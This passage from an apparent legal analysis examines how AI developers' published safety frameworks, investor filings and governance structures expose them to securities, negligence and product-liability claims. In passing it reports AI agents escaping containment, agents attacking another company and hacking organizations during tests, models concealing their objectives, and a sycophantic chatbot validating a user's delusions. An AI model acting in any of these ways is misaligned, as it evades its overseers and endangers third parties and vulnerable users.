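EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, had already used some of that evidence. On May 6, during the trial, it announced a letter asking Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026). The coalition argued that OpenAI's leaders had judged its governance structure by what they personally stood to gain, and that the nonprofit's assets might not be fully accounted for. It also cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives in questioning whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board. It asked Bonta to obtain an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI goes public, and to check whether the foundation's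 governance and its compliance with the agreement provide real independence.

The coalition has a plausible legal route. Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and he expressly reserved all his rights. Orson Aguilar, a member of the coalition, said the new evidence suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts, but he did not specify which ones. The condition is hard to invoke without a particular fact that Bonta needed and didn't get. Messages with a major investor about board members may look bad without proving that the investor chose those members.

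Bonta defended the deal when he made it, telling Fortune (2025) that after a "robust investigation" his office had secured concessions to protect charitable assets and prioritize safety. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said the company had made several changes after discussions with both attorneys general. OpenAI (2025) had told Bonta, in a letter answering an earlier petition, that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". Delaware had also hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis, to analyze the transaction, which partly answers the request for a new valuation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) criticized the outcome as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but called it a substantial improvement on the original plan.

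All of these statements predate the trial, so none of them takes the new evidence into account. The coalition's request for a compliance review seems stronger than its request for a new valuation. Bonta could carry out a review without undoing anything, and he could ask the questions at the regular meetings he already has. Reopening the division of assets would be much harder now that investors have relied on it. Bonta has since sued both the foundation and the company over the July attack, but not over the restructuring.

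### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable trust or foundation. Each develops its models inside a larger company whose founder or founders control the vote. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 percent at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026.

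These are conventional corporations, so their directors have no duty to balance profit against a public purpose. A Meta shareholder tested this in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), arguing that the directors should consider the harm Meta does to the wider economy, in which most of its shareholders also invest. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors of a conventional company owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. Under those duties, Meta's directors have to consider danger to the public only if it also threatens Meta's long-term value.

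SpaceX's shareholders may have the least power to sue. Since 2025, Texas has let companies that are listed or have at least 500 shareholders set a minimum shareholding of up to 3 percent for bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, plaintiffs could need shares worth $30 billion. xAI was once a public benefit corporation in Nevada but gave up that status in 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. The people who control a company can remove a public purpose from its charter unless someone else can block the change.

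### What does a public record add?

SB 53 applies to a large frontier developer whatever its corporate form. Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide who sits on Meta's board, but Meta must still publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties for a breach without being a shareholder or proving that any director acted in bad faith.

The required documents also help people who have power but little information. Anthropic's trustees can ask management for evidence that it met each commitment in the published framework, then decide whether to keep the directors who accepted the answers. Delaware law gives them less information. It requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its purpose only once every two years, and to publish the report only if its charter says so. OpenAI's agreement with California, by contrast, requires a public report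 every year.

Outsiders have already used this kind of record. Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The older document commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations and tests of its safeguards, while under the newer one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The newer framework also mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, whereas the older one covers internal use. Anyone relying on SB 53 to hold OpenAI to its safety promises needs to know which document contains them.

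Gadinis expects companies listed on a stock exchange to disclose much more about safety, partly because securities law requires it and partly because they want investors' trust. He thinks this incentive could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure.

Much of what matters inside a company is still not public. Not For Private Gain checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general and rated it compliant on only five. It presumed compliance on another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It rated three as potential violations, including the duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. The contract behind the safety committee's right of approval is not public, and neither is the agreement on what staff and resources the company must give the foundation. California Attorney General Rob Bonta is entitled to a copy of the contract and could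 subpoena the agreement, but journalists and ordinary ChatGPT users cannot demand either document.

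## Can investors sue over what a company says about safety?

Investors can sue a company that misled them about safety, just as they can if it misled them about revenue. Unlike a derivative suit, a successful claim pays the investors themselves. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years, and SpaceX and Anthropic went public in 2026. Investors do not appear to have sued any of them over statements about catastrophic risk, so the most useful cases are those about other dangers, such as weak passwords and unsafe aircraft.

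### What must an investor prove?

Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An investor has to prove that:

- the company made a false statement, or left out something that made its words misleading;
- the fact was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important;
- the company intended to deceive, or was reckless about the truth;
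- the investor relied on the statement when buying or selling;
- the investor lost money because the truth came out.

Materiality depends on how likely an event is and how large it would be. A 1 percent chance that a model causes a disaster could therefore be material if the disaster would bankrupt its developer.

Silence alone is not fraud under Rule 10b-5, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), but a half-truth can be. A listed developer that never mentions its agents' escapes may therefore not be liable under this rule. But if it announces 27 escapes while knowing of more than 80, as California alleges OpenAI did, investors could argue that the smaller number misled them.

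Intent is usually the hardest part of the case. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors cannot demand internal emails until they have pleaded specific facts that make fraud at least as plausible as any innocent explanation.

Investors can prove reliance more easily against a listed company. Courts presume that the market price reflects public information, so an investor who never read a safety framework can still claim to have relied on it through the price. Investors in a private company such as OpenAI don't get that presumption and would have to show that they personally relied on the company's statement. The SEC can sue either kind of company without proving reliance or loss.

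The law is much stricter about the document a company files to sell shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, even if the company was honest and careful. It is also liable for omitting facts that the SEC's rules require. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably. The company has no such defense, but it can reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the share price to fall.

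Section 11 claims also have limits. Investors can't recover more than the offering price, and they must sue within a year of when they should have discovered the error and within three years of the offering. They must also trace their shares to the misleading registration statement, as the Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Tracing is simple while every share on the market comes from the offering, but it becomes very difficult once insiders start selling other shares.

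### Why specific statements are riskier than praise

Courts usually dismiss claims over vague self-praise, which they call puffery, because no sensible investor relies on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a suit over the health insurer's statements that it had policies to comply with the law and cared about integrity. The court found the statements too generic to assure anyone that the company was complying.

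City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* contains a similar phrase. An investor could hardly sue over "strongest safeguards" alone, because nobody can say exactly what would make it false. An investor could more easily sue over a claim such as "An outside laboratory tests every model before release", because one model released without that testing would disprove it.

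A company can still be liable for praising its own safety if it knows of a particular fact that contradicts the praise. After the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC alleged that Boeing already knew from an internal review that the aircraft's flight-control software posed a safety issue. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors sued the coal company Massey Energy over its safety claims. A judge allowed the suit to proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

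Writing "we believe" does not by itself protect a company from liability. Under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision (2015), an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. A developer risks liability if it publishes its belief that its safeguards are adequate but leaves out a recent test report to the contrary.

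SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish specifics about safety, which are legally riskier than general statements. An investor suit over a false statement could cost a developer hundreds of times as much as the statute's $1 million penalty.

### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

The closest precedent is the SEC's suit against SolarWinds, the software company whose updates Russian hackers corrupted. In a "Security Statement" posted on its website in 2017, the company told customers that it followed a recognized cybersecurity framework, monitored its networks, developed software securely, enforced strong passwords, and gave employees only the access they needed for their jobs.

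In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, alleging that employees knew much of the company's security statement was untrue. In July 2024, federal judge Paul Engelmayer in Manhattan dismissed most of the case but let the central fraud claim proceed.

| What the SEC challenged | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security Statement | Survived | Its claims about passwords and access were specific, and the alleged internal records contradicted them |
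| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed | Puffery |
| Risk warnings in SEC filings | Dismissed | They described the danger of a cyberattack in strong enough terms |
| Filing that announced the attack | Dismissed | It disclosed the attack's severity, and the SEC was judging it with hindsight |
| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The statute concerns financial accounting, not cybersecurity |
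| Procedures for escalating incidents | Dismissed | SolarWinds had a system, and errors in using it did not prove that the system was deficient |

SolarWinds argued that it had written the Security Statement for customers, not investors. Engelmayer rejected this argument because investors could also read the statement on the company's website. He also found the alleged misstatements plainly material, since SolarWinds sold software to customers who cared a great deal about security. Brown remained a defendant because he had promoted the statement while allegedly knowing about the company's security weaknesses.

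The SEC dropped the case before trial in November 2025. SolarWinds paid nothing, and the SEC cannot sue again over the same claims. The SEC said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. SolarWinds' investors had settled their own suit for $26 million in 2022, after a Texas judge let claims based on the same statement proceed.

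A safety framework closely resembles the Security Statement because it too sits on a public website, describes what the company does, and concerns a risk central to the business. A safety executive who publicly vouches for the framework while writing in internal memos that little of it works would be in roughly Brown's position.

The SEC has become somewhat less willing to bring cases like this one, but private investors can sue without its approval, and they can still cite the 2024 ruling to support their claims.

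### What did Anthropic tell investors?

Anthropic's IPO filing is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026). The risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing to go public, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. SEC rules require a company to discuss the main factors that make its shares risky. A long list also protects the company, since investors will struggle to show that it hid a danger it described.

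Anthropic warns investors that people inside and outside the company fear advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also reports a warning that models have become better at concealing their objectives and that Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company also warns that the insurance industry as a whole might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe.

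In the last two warnings, Anthropic told investors that its measurements may become less reliable. It would therefore find it harder to defend a later claim that tests had shown a model to be safe, unless it repeated that qualification.

Anthropic also warns that it could face large and unpredictable legal claims if AI agents cause harm while acting for users, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The company says any safety incident could be very damaging to its business, even if it was not at fault. That is close to an admission that safety incidents are material to investors, which a plaintiff would otherwise have to prove.

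Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes a further warning that regulators have used Anthropic's disclosures as a reason to scrutinize it more closely than less transparent competitors. This is awkward for a company that supported SB 53 to tell shareholders, but it plausibly describes a drawback of candor. Lansing also argues that, because of the filing, Anthropic could not publicly deny safety concerns that its own draft confirmed. If so, securities law had some effect on what the company said before anyone sued.

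Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger considerably, partly because it mentions existential risk only briefly. People at the company have used stronger language elsewhere. Nolan reports that chief executive Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. City AM reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, puts the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade but considers the risk from current models low.

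An investor could argue, with some force, that "could pose" is misleading when the chief executive thinks the chance is at least one in ten. But both estimates were public, so it would be difficult to show that Anthropic concealed them. They are also opinions, and if the event they describe happened, no investors would be left to sue. Claims over smaller and more specific events, such as a skipped test or an unreported escape, are far more realistic.

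### Risks that have already happened

A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2018, Google found a software flaw that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users of its social network. Alphabet then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court in California allowed investors to sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The same court took a similar view of Facebook's warnings about misuse of user data, and in 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding the question.

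Anthropic's lawyers seem to have had this problem in mind. The company's SEC filing says its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Saying only that they "may be circumvented" would have left the company more exposed to investor lawsuits. The filing also states as fact that Anthropic's most capable models have shown capabilities that could meaningfully help people develop dangerous weapons.

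Another passage, which describes "a risk" that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention", is less secure. By then, according to ABC News, an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a Philadelphia homicide investigation, and the company had disclosed that its models hacked three organizations during tests. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint adds an allegation about access to Georgia's vote-count data. A plaintiff would quote the passage alongside these events. Anthropic could reply that none of them happened "at scale", and that investors already knew about those it had made public. That reply would probably work for the incidents in the news, but it wouldn't help with a serious incident the company hadn't disclosed.

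A similar question applies to SpaceX's filing, which, according to Gizmodo, warns that the ability of the company's chatbot, Grok, to create "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" might damage its reputation. Users had already made such images in large numbers by January 2026. Whether the word "potential" misled investors would depend on what else was in the filing about those images and the investigations that followed.

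Since 2023, SEC rules have also required listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The theft of a leading model's weights would very likely qualify, whether or not anyone was hurt. An attack by a developer's own agents on another company might not, because the SEC's definition concerns threats to the listed company's systems and information. A listed developer in OpenAI's position after the Hugging Face attack might therefore not have to report it under either this rule or SB 53.

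### How far does the law protect forecasts?

The 1995 statute protects forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. A company is not liable for a forecast that turns out wrong if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without adequate warnings, an investor has to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

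This safe harbor does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on it for its prospectus. An older, judge-made doctrine gives some protection there, since specific warnings can make it unreasonable to rely on a forecast. Anthropic can use the statutory safe harbor for most of what it says to investors now that its shares are trading.

Neither rule protects a false statement about the present. *Operational AI Washing*, a Law360 article by lawyers, warns about sentences that combine a statement about the present with a forecast. In "We test every model for cyberattack capability and expect our safeguards to keep pace," only the second half is a forecast. If the company has stopped testing some models, the first half is false, and calling the whole sentence forward-looking won't protect it. The article recommends that, before publication, a named person check every public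 claim about AI against the company's latest internal technical assessment.

### A sentence that stops being true

Suppose a developer publishes a framework in January that includes the sentence "An independent laboratory tests every frontier model for biological weapons risk before release." The sentence is true at the time. In March, to save three weeks per launch, the head of research decides that only models trained from scratch need outside testing and tells the team in an internal message, but nobody changes the framework.

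In May the company releases an upgraded model without the outside test and states in its transparency report that it followed the framework. In June it goes public, selling 50 million shares at $100 each, and repeats the January sentence in its prospectus. In October a newspaper reveals the March decision, and the shares fall to $80.

The January sentence was true when the company published it, so by itself it is a poor basis for a fraud claim. Courts disagree about whether companies must update statements that later become false, and they rarely impose such a duty. But investors could point out that the sentence stayed on the website, much as SolarWinds' statement did for years. They would have a stronger argument about the May report, because it was already false when the company published it.

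Fraud under Rule 10b-5 also requires intent or recklessness. If the head of research approved the report, there is a strong inference of one or the other. If a policy employee wrote it without knowing about the March message, the company may have been only careless, which is not enough. Investors would then ask why nobody checked with the research team.

The prospectus is the company's biggest problem, because Section 11 can make the company liable for a material misstatement in it even if nobody there knew the statement was false. Investors still have to show that outside testing was material, and the company would argue that buyers cared about revenue and growth. That argument would be difficult to make if the prospectus also warned that any safety incident could seriously damage the business.

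If the company proves that disappointing sales figures published the same day caused $12 of the $20 fall, the remaining $8 per share, across 50 million shares, comes to as much as $400 million. Under SB 53, the company might face penalties for three violations: failing to publish the change, failing to follow its framework, and making a false statement about compliance. The maximum total penalty would then be $3 million.

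The company could have avoided all of this by publishing the March change with a reason, as SB 53 requires, and correcting the prospectus. Investors might have disliked the new policy, but they can't sue over bad news that a company tells them honestly. Anthropic openly amended a core safety principle in early 2026, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute accused it of dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Her criticism is serious, but an open change does not deceive investors about current policy.

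Keeping public statements current takes work because safety policies change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary document that the company calls "living", went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, which covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control and the security of model weights. Each revision of either document can make an old blog post, sales presentation or draft prospectus inaccurate. Calling a policy voluntary does not excuse a false claim that the company follows it.

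### Can a company stop its investors from suing?

SpaceX has tried to limit investor suits in advance. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* describes terms in the company's public offering that send shareholder disputes to arbitration or the Texas Business Court and prohibit class actions. A class action lets one investor sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. If investors have to bring claims separately, someone who lost $500 has little reason to hire a lawyer.

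Lawyers told Law360 that SpaceX's arbitration terms would certainly face a court challenge and could leave the company with an impractical number of separate arbitrations. Large funds with losses in the millions could still afford to bring their own cases. But arbitration is usually private, so other investors and the public would learn less about what the company knew.

### Penalties for exaggerated AI claims

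Regulators have taken action against companies for "AI washing", or overstating what their AI can do or how much they use it. In March 2024, the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about using AI. In January 2025, it settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold AI for taking restaurant orders, and imposed no fine. Presto had claimed that its product eliminated the need for human order-taking, but people were helping with the vast majority of orders.

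The most serious case concerned Nate, a privately held shopping-app company. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand, and the rate of automation was effectively zero.

These cases are simpler than a dispute about catastrophic risk would be, because investigators can count how many orders a person handled but can't easily determine whether a model would deceive its developer. A lawsuit about safety would be just as simple, though, if the false statement were about a procedure, such as whether a promised test took place.

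States are also treating safety claims as marketing claims. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, alleging that the company falsely marketed Grok and its social network X as generally safe, according to The News International's *Two States sue SpaceX over Grok-generated deepfakes and alleged safety failures* (2026). Because this is a consumer protection suit, the states don't have to show that any investor lost money. But if they prove their allegations, shareholders could use the same evidence.

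### Should companies disclose how their boards oversee AI?

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to represent investors' interests, recommended new AI disclosures on December 4, 2025. It wanted the SEC to require listed companies to define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee its use, if at all, and report its material effects on their operations and on consumers. The committee noted that only about 15 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed information about board oversight of AI.

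The recommendation does not bind the SEC. SEC chairman Paul Atkins argued that the agency should resist writing detailed disclosure rules for every new development, because existing rules already require companies to disclose what is material. A specific rule looks unlikely while he is in charge.

Existing rules require listed companies to describe the board's role in overseeing risk in general and cybersecurity in particular. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* notes that the law sets minimum requirements for matters such as audit committees but none for AI governance. The committee's proposal would have filled only part of that gap, since a company with no board oversight could have complied by admitting it, though few boards would want to publish that admission.

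SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe their internal governance, and investors can read those descriptions. If a developer's framework says that a board committee reviews every major release, but the committee stops meeting, shareholders may have a fraud claim as well as evidence that the directors failed in their duty of oversight.

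## How do disclosures affect claims by people who are harmed?

The state disclosure laws give injured people no right to sue, so victims have to rely on ordinary injury law, mainly negligence and product liability. Unlike investors, they don't have to show that they relied on the company's disclosures. If a patient dies after a cyberattack on a hospital, the developer's safety framework can help prove what the company knew about the danger and what it could have done, even if the patient had never heard of the framework.

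No court has yet decided how much weight a document published under SB 53 carries in an injury case. Most suits so far concern chatbots' conversations with vulnerable users, and many involve deaths in 2025, before the law took effect.

### Negligence and product liability

In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. The jury compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonably careful company would have done in the same position.

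Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) describes three kinds of defect, which are in the design, the manufacturing or the warnings. California has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This shift in the burden of proof helps people who sue an AI developer, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

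Product liability traditionally covers physical goods, so plaintiffs first have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product. A Florida mother brought the leading case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, but a harmful sentence is harder to classify because a model's output results from its design.

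People can sue for negligence without proving that the feature that harmed them is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. California's courts are still deciding whether such features are products.

### What can a safety framework prove?

A plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements as evidence against it, including the safety framework that SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish.

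A framework can help show that the danger was foreseeable. A company that named the danger in its framework and set a threshold for it will find it difficult to argue, as developers of new technology often do, that nobody could have predicted what went wrong. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". The Future of Privacy Forum points out that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was narrower, covering only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A developer that assessed a risk could still argue that it reasonably found the risk negligible.

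Frameworks are less useful when the family of a single chatbot user sues over harm to that user, because they deal with mass casualties and enormous damage. System cards often cover a wider range of harms. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI published test results on how its models handled signs of suicidal intent and emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

A framework can also show that the company knew of a safer course. Suppose a developer isolates one model from the internet during testing, as its framework promises, but fails to isolate the next one. It would have difficulty claiming that isolation was impossible. If the developer weakens the promise instead, SB 53 requires it to publish its reasons within 30 days. A jury might be unsympathetic if the reason was that isolation slowed releases.

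Other companies' frameworks can also show what is customary in the industry. If four of the five leading developers have outsiders test their models for cyberattack capability, the fifth will look careless. In SB 53's findings, as archived by AGORA, the legislature calls the creation, use and publication of frameworks an "industry best practice". But custom does not settle what reasonable care requires. In the T.J. Hooper case (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

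SB 53 mentions due care only in its findings, so Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates the Act's effect when it claims that the catastrophic risk standard creates a duty of care for courts and regulators to apply. Sarah Abrams, head of claims at the insurer Baleen Specialty, more cautiously expects SB 53 to influence the standard of care. Courts usually let juries hear about a company's internal safety rules but don't treat those rules as the legal standard, partly because doing so would leave a company with high standards worse off than one with none.

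### What does a published risk estimate change?

Hand later expressed reasonable care as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. Reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. California courts don't instruct juries to use this formula, but lawyers and economists often use it to analyze what care requires.

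Suppose a developer decides not to spend $20 million on a system that stops its agents from reaching outside networks, and the agents then cause $2 billion in damage. The precaution was worth taking if it would have reduced the probability of that damage by more than 1 percentage point, because 1 percent of $2 billion is $20 million.

If the developer has published no estimate of the risk, the jury has to rely on each side's expert. The plaintiffs' expert might put the probability of harm at 3 percent and the developer's expert at 0.2 percent, and the jury would have little basis for choosing between them. If the developer's transparency report had put the probability at 2 percent, its lawyers would struggle to defend the 0.2 percent estimate, though they could argue that the precaution would not have removed the whole risk.

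| Evidence | Reduction in probability | Expected harm avoided | Was the $20 million precaution due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' expert | 3 points | $60 million | Yes |
| Company's expert | 0.2 points | $4 million | No |
| Published estimate of 2 percent, if the precaution always works | 2 points | $40 million | Yes |
| Published estimate of 2 percent, if the precaution cuts the risk only to 1.2 percent | 0.8 points | $16 million | No |

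A low published estimate could help the company. If the company had honestly published 0.2 percent before the attack, a jury might find that number more credible than one produced for trial. But the published number would badly damage the company's case if an internal memo from the same month put the risk at 2 percent.

A developer can usually satisfy SB 53 by reporting whether a model is above or below a threshold, so plaintiffs are more likely to find numerical probabilities in the developer's internal documents than in its disclosures.

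### Is breaking SB 53 automatically negligent?

In many states, a person who breaks a safety law is presumed negligent, a doctrine that lawyers call negligence per se. It would let a plaintiff use a violation of SB 53 to show a lack of reasonable care, without arguing about what a careful developer would have done. California's version is in Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 669*, and it has four conditions:

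1. The defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
2. The violation caused death, injury or property damage.
3. The harm came from the kind of event the law was designed to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the group the law was designed to protect.

A jury normally decides the first two points and the judge decides the last two, according to California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025). A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonably prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

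In the earlier example, a developer skipped a promised cyberattack test, and its model later attacked a hospital network. The developer clearly violated SB 53, but causation is harder to prove. The plaintiffs must show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the company would then have prevented the attack. A false statement about compliance would be an even weaker basis for a claim, because the statement itself probably injured nobody.

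An autonomous cyberattack with mass casualties fits the third condition because it is the kind of event the Act covers. If only 12 patients died, the company would point to the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The families could answer that the Act covers the risk of a large disaster, and that the attack was that kind of event even though it killed fewer people. A single user's suicide would almost certainly fail this condition. Members of the public have a fair claim to be the protected group under the fourth condition, because the legislature's findings refer to public safety and "collective safety".

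Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under the Act, and the company would first object that this rules out a private claim. But the Act also preserves rights and remedies under existing law. Negligence per se only affects how a plaintiff proves an ordinary negligence claim, and the jury instruction describes it as "not a separate cause of action".

A better objection is that the legislature never decided what safe conduct is. According to a California Supreme Court decision quoted in the jury instruction, courts adopt a statute's standard when lawmakers have "generalized a standard from the experience of the community". Under SB 53, each company writes its own standard. A judge might be reluctant to presume a company negligent for not running a test that it had promised but its competitors had not.

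The families could reply that the legislature did make one choice for every large developer by requiring it to comply with its framework. I think the company has the stronger argument, though a judge could reasonably disagree if the broken promise was specific and obviously meant to prevent injury. Even if the judge refuses to apply the presumption, the families can offer the broken promise as ordinary evidence of negligence. Other states treat violations differently. In Illinois, for instance, violating a safety statute is evidence of negligence but does not establish it.

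Plaintiffs already use negligence per se against OpenAI, but they rely on laws much older than the safety disclosure laws. Spill's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which reposts an article by the law professor Eugene Volokh, lists four suits that rely on California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. One of them also cites the state's manslaughter law.

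### Raine v. OpenAI and related cases

The best-known suit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that the company had technology that could block conversations, used it on requests for copyrighted material, and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. If they prove this, they will have good evidence that a safer design was available.

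Much of the Raines' other evidence also comes from OpenAI's records and publications. They allege that the company's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nobody intervened. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to compare successive versions of the rules that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT's behavior. They allege that OpenAI originally instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, then in May 2024 instructed it to continue such conversations. OpenAI had published these rules voluntarily. SB 53 will allow plaintiffs to make more comparisons like this one, at least for catastrophic risks.

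OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. It says that he violated its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The family may find it harder to prove causation than to prove what OpenAI knew.

In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* and 12 similar suits so the parties could share evidence and the court could resolve common legal questions together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By December there were 33 suits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

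According to AI Productivity, many of these plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too ready to agree with users. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the warnings existed and find out who received them. A warning before the launch would help prove negligence, and one that reached senior management could also support punitive damages. California allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in, authorized or ratified conduct that amounts to malice, oppression or fraud.

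A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports an allegation that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. Adams's estate has a separate suit among the coordinated cases. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That reason is unrelated to whether OpenAI was at fault.

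Garcia came closest to testing how much internal warnings matter. The judge found that the mother had adequately alleged that Google knew of the dangers and gave the chatbot's developer significant help, according to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group on her side. Her complaint cited concerns that Google employees had raised about such technology. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this and several similar cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

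### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn the police?

The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raise a different question because the victims were not ChatGPT users. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025, but she opened another. Chief executive Sam Altman later wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in February that OpenAI employees had debated whether to alert the police.

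By September, 37 claims were pending against OpenAI and Altman (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier said the newest suits followed OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province then filed its own suit over the company's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

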